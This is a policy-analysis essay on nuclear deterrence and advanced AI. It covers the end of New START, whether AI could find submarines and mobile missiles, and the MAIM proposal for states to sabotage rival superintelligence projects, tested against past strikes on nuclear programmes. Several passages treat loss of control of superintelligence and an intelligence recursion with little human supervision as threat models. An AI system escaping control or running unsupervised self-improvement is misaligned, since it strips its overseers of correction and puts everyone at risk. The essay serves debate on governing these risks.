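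New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without the limit, both countries can add stored warheads to missiles they already have.

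The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but for two decades it described its defences as protection against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, later named Golden Dome, that was also meant to stop attacks from major powers, and in May he put the cost at $175 billion. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

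A third large nuclear power makes it harder to agree on new limits. Three countries can all have second-strike forces at once, but they cannot all match their two rivals combined. If each has 1,000 warheads and one of them builds up to 2,000, the other two each face 3,000. An American force large enough to destroy both the Russian and the Chinese arsenals would also look to each of those governments like one built to destroy its own arsenal twice over. Wirtz saw one restraining effect, since an attacker that uses its warheads on one rival is weaker against the other.

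### Whether AI could find the weapons

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether artificial intelligence could end mutual assured destruction. To do so, it would have to help a state find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take each possibility seriously but doubt that any will remove the threat of retaliation. Pimpale (2026) is more worried, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could end mutual deterrence.

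Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar does not work through seawater, the search covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for surface wakes. But the defender can jam those sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A single submarine that escapes could carry up to 200 warheads.

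AI is better suited to finding mobile missiles because the United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can read. Faster analysis would reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs. Suppose that a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and that a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. If the last sighting is 30 minutes old when the warheads arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, and the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover that area. If the sighting is ten minutes old, about 11 are enough. The defender could raise that number to 44 by doubling the launcher's speed, and three convincing decoys for every launcher would have a similar effect. Roads and mountains would change these figures. Even a country without advanced AI can afford camouflage nets and decoys. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes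 the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together.

AI could also help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, unless the rival has spoiled the data by disguising its test flights. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

Command systems are the most uncertain case. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and AI would not help a bomb reach them. Their computer networks may have flaws that a capable AI could find, and even a short delay in the order to retaliate would give an attacker more time to hunt for launchers. But the attacker cannot test its method on the real network without risking discovery, and even a successful attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case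 the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### Fearon's answer to superintelligence

These difficulties might not stop a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The political scientist James Fearon argues that they would, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025). He complains that people can invent endless threats if they assume a future AI could do anything physics allows, so he asks what even a superintelligence could not do.

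Fearon argues that a superintelligent AI could not predict a coin toss made in private, so it could not know which route a general would choose at random before he gave the order. It also could not exactly forecast events that depend on vast numbers of hidden interactions, such as the success of a first strike. If a state with superintelligence built a perfect missile shield, its rivals could smuggle in small nuclear bombs, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon concludes that such a state would still find it very dangerous to invade a nuclear state that lacked superintelligence. He admits he has no answer if an AI could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be the main problem.

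The coin toss is his weakest example, because an attacker who can watch a launcher continuously does not need to predict where it will go. The argument from complexity is much stronger, because the attacker has to succeed everywhere on the first attempt. Lalwani makes a related point by imagining an adviser who tells the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's weapons are. The president would have to risk American cities on that claim. Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites with approval, thinks AI may even help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Geist described AI as a "fog of war machine".

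Fearon's argument depends on the weaker state noticing the danger in time to respond. Silos and submarines take years to build, but Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Nets, decoys and dispersal take much less time, so a sudden breakthrough would have to overcome those defenses first. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities could change her conclusion.

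Some of the countermeasures would also be dangerous. A thief could steal a bomb hidden in a foreign warehouse, an accident with it would look like an attack, and a government that found it might think war had begun. Fearon grants that an arms race to restore assured destruction would bring its own risks. States may therefore keep the threat of retaliation but lose much of the safety it was supposed to provide.

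### Why an unfounded fear is still dangerous

Russian commentators dismissed Lieber and Press's calculations in 2006, but *Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk 2006) describes sharp criticism across the country and eager speculation about why the article had appeared. A government may take precautions without believing that a rival can disarm it. It may prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital.

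Launch on warning can raise the risk of nuclear war even if no country is able to disarm another. Suppose a country that used to wait for confirmed explosions adopts the policy. If it has one serious false alarm every ten years, and its leaders have a one percent chance of believing each one, the policy adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear war, or nearly 10 percentage points over a century.

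AI makes fears of a first strike hard to settle. States can count silos and interceptors by satellite, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capabilities this way, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The stronger state cannot easily reassure its rival, because it would have to prove that it has not found a way into the rival's systems. Rendall et al. conclude that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

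Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information if it thought a rival was close to building an AI that could neutralise its deterrent. Attacking the rival's nuclear forces would be suicidal while those forces could still retaliate, so the state's leaders would have reason to look for a way to stop the AI project instead.

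## Mutual sabotage as a proposed deterrent among AI powers

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published the best-known plan for stopping a rival's AI project in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models.

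Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were partly arguing against a crash programme for advanced AI, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. They expected it to lead to "extreme escalation" and, at worst, to kill everyone. A commission advising the US Congress had recommended such a programme in November 2024.

### Why rivals would attack the project

Their argument has four steps.

1. If one state alone has superintelligence, or builds it and loses control of it, the survival of every rival is in danger.
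2. Rivals can easily disrupt a large AI project.
3. They will therefore disrupt any project that seems likely to produce superintelligence.
4. Governments can foresee this, so none will bid for a monopoly.

Rivals have reason to fear a superintelligence project whether or not the state running it keeps control of the AI. A state that keeps control might design new weapons faster than others could counter them, or find a way around their nuclear deterrents. If it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Promises of peaceful use would not help much, since Russia, for example, would hardly feel safe relying on one from Washington.

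Critics replied that the United States and China seemed to be only months apart in AI, which is far from dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that a small lead could grow very quickly through an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. They think a state would also be most likely to lose control at this stage, because people would be supervising very little of the work.

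Nuclear states may have less to fear than this suggests. If Fearon is right that even a superintelligence could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, Russia and China could tolerate an American lead in AI, much as China accepted having a tiny nuclear force for decades. But their leaders could not test Fearon's argument in advance, and a nuclear arsenal does not protect against an AI that nobody controls.

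The claim that AI projects are easy to disrupt is more straightforward. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the hardware costs billions of dollars and fills data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow them down relative to their competitors.

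*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper that prefers deterrence to a race, warns that AI could make covert sabotage much harder by improving surveillance and security. That would leave states with only the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the name MAIM for both a situation they think already exists and a policy they recommend. They think the AI powers are already vulnerable to one another's sabotage, which makes this kind of deterrence the default. They want governments to maintain it and make the standoff safer.

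The description is doubtful because, although states may well be able to sabotage one another's projects, that deters nobody until governments believe the threat and change their plans in response. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, which the threat should discourage. In their essay, written six months after the original paper, they call the default "unstructured preemption" and present MAIM as something states could build from it. That is more plausible, but it makes peace depend on governments taking advice, as Waltz's argument did.

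The advice begins with an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe responses: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. The milder steps are supposed to warn a government of what will follow if it ignores them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add several measures to keep an attack from happening by mistake or from spreading:

- Governments should discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, so that ordinary commercial AI is not a target. An intelligence recursion is their main example of a line that no state should cross. Whether such lines can be clear enough, and whether rivals could see anyone crossing them, is the most disputed part of the plan.
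- States should let one another verify what their data centres are doing, possibly with AI systems carrying out the inspections.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill few people.
- States should avoid fortifying their data centres against attack.

Verification would work differently here than in 1946, when inspections would have given the Americans a list of Soviet targets. Under MAIM, each government is supposed to know where the other's projects are and be able to stop them, so a state that accepts the arrangement has no secret target list to protect. But a government that is behind in AI has more reason to accept it than one that is ahead.

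The advice against fortification follows the example of the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers' cities open to retaliation. If a state began to bury its data centres or surround them with defences, its rivals might attack before it finished, believing that it was preparing a bid for dominance.

The comparison fits only partly, because the treaty let each country defend some of its missile silos. A data centre close to producing superintelligence is more like a missile than a city, and leaving it exposed invites the kind of attack that silos and submarines were meant to discourage.

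The threat of retaliation would restrain an attacker, though. A rival whose data centre was wrecked would still have its spies, hackers and missiles, so it could do the same in return. The attacker would then lose its own project too, and neither side would have gained a lead.

### Preemption in place of retaliation

Several critics objected that MAIM lacks the features that make mutual assured destruction work. The AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, for example, doubted that states could reliably retaliate for sabotage or even tell who was responsible.

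Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. They say the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid. MAD relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on preemption, disrupting a project before it becomes a mortal threat. A state can do this without a second-strike force, and it does not need to identify an attacker because nobody has attacked yet. They also note that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions about rational leaders and secure weapons have often been strained.

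Sabotage can stop a project even if the victim never learns who did it. Attribution still matters afterwards, because the victim may want revenge and its retaliation could start a wider war. If three or four states could have carried out the attack, the victim may punish the wrong one. It may also punish a foreign government for a fire that one of its own technicians started.

"Preemption" is also too favourable a term, because strategists usually keep it for a strike on an enemy that is about to attack. Sabotaging a project that might one day be dangerous is a preventive attack, which is much harder to justify in international law. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this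 "mistakes self-defense for aggression". A state whose data centre was sabotaged would probably see it as aggression.

### Deterring use and preventing acquisition

MAD deters two states from using weapons that both already have. Each keeps its arsenal as long as it does not attack, so it gives up nothing by maintaining the status quo. Both can also recognise a violation, because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Retaliation is also about as frightening in the fortieth year of the standoff as in the first.

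MAIM is meant to keep a state from acquiring superintelligence, which nobody has yet. The state's rivals have to act on forecasts about its research, because a threat to sabotage a superintelligence may be worthless once it exists. Waiting for better evidence would make them less likely to attack a harmless project, but they may then be too late to stop a dangerous one.

The penalty is also smaller under MAIM. An attacker under MAD loses its cities, whereas a sabotaged state loses mainly its project, which it would also have lost by giving up voluntarily. Rehman and his colleagues made this objection, and David Abecassis made a similar one. In Snyder's terms, MAIM relies mostly on denial and MAD mostly on punishment.

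Under MAD, as Brodie saw, even a small chance of retaliation can be enough to deter an attack. For the AI case, suppose a government values sole possession of superintelligence at 100 units and the attempt costs 5. The table shows how likely its rivals' sabotage would have to be to make the attempt not worth making, depending on how much further damage the government expects to suffer if they stop it.

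| Further damage if rivals stop the project | Chance of being stopped that would deter the government |
|---|---|
| None | above 95% |
| 50 units | above 63% |
| 500 units | above 16% |

If the government would lose only the project to sabotage, its rivals must be almost certain of success to deter it. A much smaller chance would be enough if the government expected to lose several times what it hoped to gain. No data centre is worth that much, so the loss would have to come from a major war. MAIM is therefore a strong deterrent when sabotage might escalate to war between nuclear powers, and in that case most of its strength comes from nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* also counts the threat of military escalation as an objection to MAIM, though it still favours MAIM over a race.

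Fear of losing control could restrain a government without any threat of sabotage from rivals. If the same government believed the superintelligence had a 50% chance of escaping its control, and valued that outcome at minus 100 units, finishing the project would be worth zero on average, so the government would have no reason to start, whatever its rivals did.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it does not deter everyone. A state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily to protect the project, which would slow it down. It might also choose safer methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. These benefits are real, but they are closer to those of a slow arms race than to those of a stable peace.

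The nearest precedents for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are preventive attacks on nuclear programmes, which states have considered much more often than they have carried out.

### The bombs that rivals decided not to stop

In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention, had similar thoughts. Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet programme. It had few bombs, did not know where all the Soviet plants were, and could not have kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. It also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the first Soviet test took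 place in August 1949.

American officials came closer to attacking China. President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to one of his advisers. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that Kennedy's administration sent spy planes and satellites over the Chinese plants, drew up contingency plans for air attacks, and discussed a commando raid with the government of Taiwan. Kennedy mused aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities, since the Chinese had "only got a couple". He also tried to interest the Soviet Union in joint action, but Khrushchev refused.

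In late 1963 a State Department official, Robert Johnson, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not seriously threaten American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was still attracted to using force. But by the summer of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and did not want a confrontation. China tested its bomb that October.

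American intelligence had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, and was shocked to discover that it used enriched uranium. An attack based on that assumption might have concentrated on the wrong plants. The fear behind the planning also turned out to be exaggerated. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite the American plans as a precedent for MAIM, but the United States, though badly frightened by its rival's project, seriously considered ways of sabotaging it and then came to accept the result.

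Other governments also considered attacking nuclear programmes but held back. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Egypt considered attacking Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war over North Korea's programme, but settled for a diplomatic agreement.

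It is not entirely clear why some governments attack and others don't. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programmes or seriously considered it. They found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not explain restraint. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, and they would accept high costs if the threat seemed serious enough. This supports the claim that frightened rivals will act. But Fuhrmann also writes that expected military costs helped dissuade Washington from bombing China and North Korea. In his survey, only Iraq attacked a state that already had nuclear weapons, when it fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed. The other states attacked could not have retaliated with nuclear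 weapons, whereas the United States and China both could.

### Strikes on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iran, then at war with Iraq, had bombed it the previous September with little effect. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel. Many American officials came to agree. After the Gulf War of 1991, Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier.

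Waltz thought at the time that the raid had made Arab governments more determined to get the bomb, and later evidence from Iraq largely supports him. *Revisiting Osirak*, by the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses new Iraqi sources to show that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route, and the programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam responded to the raid by increasing scientists and money tenfold. The American political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the case to illustrate what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

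Osirak also seems to have been the wrong target. In the 2011 Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq wanted to gain experience there that it could later use in a reactor inspectors did not monitor, and that it did not intend to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak itself.

Israel's September 2007 attack on a reactor at al-Kibar, in Syria, went much better for the attacker. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help and had not yet started it up. After the attack, Syria bulldozed the ruins, few governments complained, and there is no sign that it rebuilt the programme.

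Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the outcome of an attack on a nuclear program depends on how advanced the program is. A country that has only begun may decide that starting again would be too expensive, but one that already knows how to make bomb material can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives its leaders a reason to want a deterrent. The results are mixed for countries in between.

The wider record of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 supports the same conclusion. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme modestly, and wartime attacks did less because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The most effective attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker also had the weakest legal case for them.

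MAIM would face the same difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja justify sabotage by the danger of an intelligence recursion already under way. By then the target state would have its best researchers, its most capable models and several copies of its models and code. Nuclear programmes attacked at a comparable stage have recovered fastest. An earlier attack might be more effective, but its target would look like an ordinary AI company.

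### Iran since Stuxnet

Iran has faced nearly every step of the escalation ladder. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at a plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service, but it replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium continued to grow. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

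The worm disguised its effects so that the operators would blame faulty machines. This helped it do damage but made it useless as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can be wary of sabotage without knowing who is behind it, but it must know that sabotage is happening. Covert action therefore conflicts with deterrence, and the middle of the ladder depends on both.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists. The United States then bombed three of the sites, including Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. Before the attacks Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimate reported by Scientific American. That was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Estimates of the delay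 to the programme in American and Israeli intelligence reports ranged from one or two years to "several", according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel*.

In their reply three months later, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison looks less encouraging now. At the end of February 2026, only eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, with the stated aim of keeping it from building a bomb. After three months of fighting, the IAEA sent its members a report that made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear program, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026).

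The attacks have also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran had declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that neither year's attacks appeared to have hit the site (The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear chief*). He thought much of the highly enriched uranium was probably still buried at Isfahan. But by June the agency had been unable to inspect the bombed sites for a year and had no information on the stockpile (Ynetnews, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026).

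An interim deal between Washington and Tehran that month was supposed to bring the inspectors back. The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Grossi said the deal gave them access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. In August Iran was still keeping them out of its most sensitive sites. Officials and experts quoted in Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* said the strikes had slowed the programme significantly but had not ended it.

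A supporter of MAIM could fairly answer that Iran has no known nuclear weapon and that Germany, Iraq and Syria never got one. These four are the only countries whose suspected weapons programmes an enemy physically attacked before they had a bomb. Rivals did not attack the facilities of the ten countries that did get a bomb, at least until they had one. But the raids deserve only part of the credit, because the Allies defeated Germany, and a war in 1991 and years of inspections ended Iraq's programme. The ten also include the United States, the Soviet Union and China, the kind of great powers that MAIM is supposed to restrain.

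Iran is a better example of prevention by force than of deterrence. Its leaders had seen the attacks on Osirak, al-Kibar and their own centrifuges, and they still enriched uranium to a level with hardly any civilian use. The threat of attack may have helped dissuade them from building a weapon. If so, it left them close enough to a bomb to frighten their enemies but without one to deter them. PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, concludes that the war has shown that staying at the threshold was a mistake, and that Iran must now choose between limiting its ambitions and resuming work on a weapon. A state nearing superintelligence might face a similar choice, and it would have more reason to rush to finish if its programme were moving fast.

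Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable. Delays as long as those that attacks have caused in nuclear programmes might be enough, if governments used the time. In Iran's case, the next war began eight months into the delay.

### Other versions of the idea

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites a 2022 proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues that is almost the reverse of MAIM. They suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This is closer to MAD, since it deters an attack and lets both sides keep what they have. It would also protect a project heading for superintelligence, which MAIM would leave open to attack.

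In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, relies on punishment instead of sabotage. States would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained by breaking it. More unusually, the agreement would also include instructions for a future superintelligence on how to remedy the violation that created it. The proposal avoids the problem of a penalty that leaves a violator no worse off than giving up would, but only if somebody can still punish a state that has superintelligence, or if the superintelligence cares what the agreement said.

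The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, goes furthest towards a common authority. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few monitored sites in remote places and develop AI there. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to switch the computers off. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack the sites, including the organisation's own if someone had captured the organisation.

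This resembles the Atomic Development Authority of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had no way to enforce its rules. The new proposal uses sabotage for enforcement and keeps the number of people near the target small. It still requires the leading AI states to hand over most of their computers. They would probably refuse, in which case the strategy calls for other countries to pressure them by announcing in advance what they would attack, so a plan to make sabotage safer would begin with more threats of it.

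All the versions that depend on sabotage need AI projects to be secure against criminals but vulnerable to foreign governments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that discusses a similar regime under the name "Threat of Sabotage", points out that the projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but insecure enough for foreign governments to follow their progress and disable them, more than once if necessary. Such a level of security may exist, because intelligence agencies are better at breaking in than criminals are. But the companies would have to maintain that level while their own AI systems were getting better at both attack and defence.

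## Whether rivals could see and stop a dangerous AI project

A government that threatens sabotage to deter a rival from building superintelligence must be able to tell when the rival is trying to build it. The rival must also believe that the sabotage would happen and would work. Critics began to dispute these assumptions within weeks of the publication of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

David Abecassis wrote one of the most systematic critiques for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he took seven conditions for successful deterrence from the general literature:

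1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. Others can monitor the line.
3. They can explain clearly where it is.
4. They are able to carry out their threat.
5. They are willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney made a similar list from nuclear deterrence and added that a victim must know who attacked it. The table compares nuclear deterrence with MAIM on the five points that critics dispute most.

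| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Firing a nuclear weapon at a rival | Fully automated AI research, which companies approach gradually | Fails unless governments agree on a measurable limit |
| A visible crossing | Satellites and radars detect missiles within minutes | Satellites can see large data centres but not the work inside | Fails for the work inside, though inspections could supply it |
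| A known attacker | A missile's track usually shows where it came from | Sabotage can look like a fault or another country's work | Uncertain, and inspections would help little |
| A response that works | Surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's cities | Sabotage could delay a project but might not stop it | Uncertain |
| A threat that is believed | Governments have planned around retaliation for decades | A state would have to risk war with a nuclear power over a forecast | Uncertain, though inspections would help |

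### A line that companies approach gradually

AI research has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to approach superintelligence in steps too small to fight over, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Abecassis objects that an intelligence recursion, the main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about the latest point at which a rival could react. A rival that waits until thousands of AIs are designing their successors has almost no time to recover from a mistake. But an earlier red line would cover a great deal of ordinary business, because a model that is better at commercial programming is usually better at AI research too. Users can also make a model more capable after training by giving it tools, and even its developers cannot reliably predict how good it will be.

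Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives another example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly which incursions would lead a NATO country to shoot down its jets or drones, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

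These examples show that a vague line can restrain a government that has no need to go near it. No country has to attack a power grid to run a normal economy. AI companies, however, approach the line by doing what their customers pay them to do. Under a vague threat, they would have little idea which product to cancel, and the threat would become less frightening each time a new model provoked no response.

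Hendrycks and Khoja also think states could clarify their lines through talks, and through mild sabotage if talks failed. That would help if governments could agree on what to measure, but the leading companies' own figures for 2026 support different conclusions. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the company's own thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

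OpenAI's figures look quite different. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. As recently as June 2026, the agents had logged less effort than the humans.

Suppose China had announced that it would act once machines did more than half of an American company's AI research. Agents at OpenAI were doing about three-quarters of the work, measured by effort, and had passed half over the summer. DeepMind was at about 12 percent, measured by the share of code changes that needed no human. Both measures are reasonable, and a company accused of crossing the line could choose whichever suited it.

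Even a single company can describe its position in more than one way. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is compatible with the October report. But a foreign intelligence officer who read only the headline might think the intelligence recursion had begun.

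Some people inside the companies want an exact limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage when models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much better at AI research.

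Loss would give rivals the precise line that MAIM lacks, but they could not measure it from outside. The discussion does help Hendrycks and Khoja by showing wide agreement on what to avoid. Kaplan wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In July 2026, employees of the main Western AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. Their statement, reproduced in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating such research.

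### What can be seen from outside

Hendrycks and Khoja's best-supported claim is that AI projects are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a private research group, locates the largest data centres and estimates their size using satellite images, permits and other public information. In September 2026 it estimated the capacity of Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts, the most of any AI data centre in operation. In November it estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Intelligence agencies can presumably find and measure such sites at least as well.

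The size of a data centre is a limited guide to what its owner has achieved. This is the central point of the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argued that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much as chips, and that satellites cannot photograph them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having used far less hardware than its American competitors needed for their models, senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

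Kaplan's article supports Arnold. It disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the number. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A red line at that threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

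Such a project could be fairly small. By a rough calculation, about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, chips introduced in 2022, could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 percent of that in a real training run. The chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2, and newer chips would need less power. Far more sites could host a run of this size than could host the largest runs.

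The day after Kaplan's article appeared, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the disclosure was really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic had said only "most" models, so its strongest ones might have used more.

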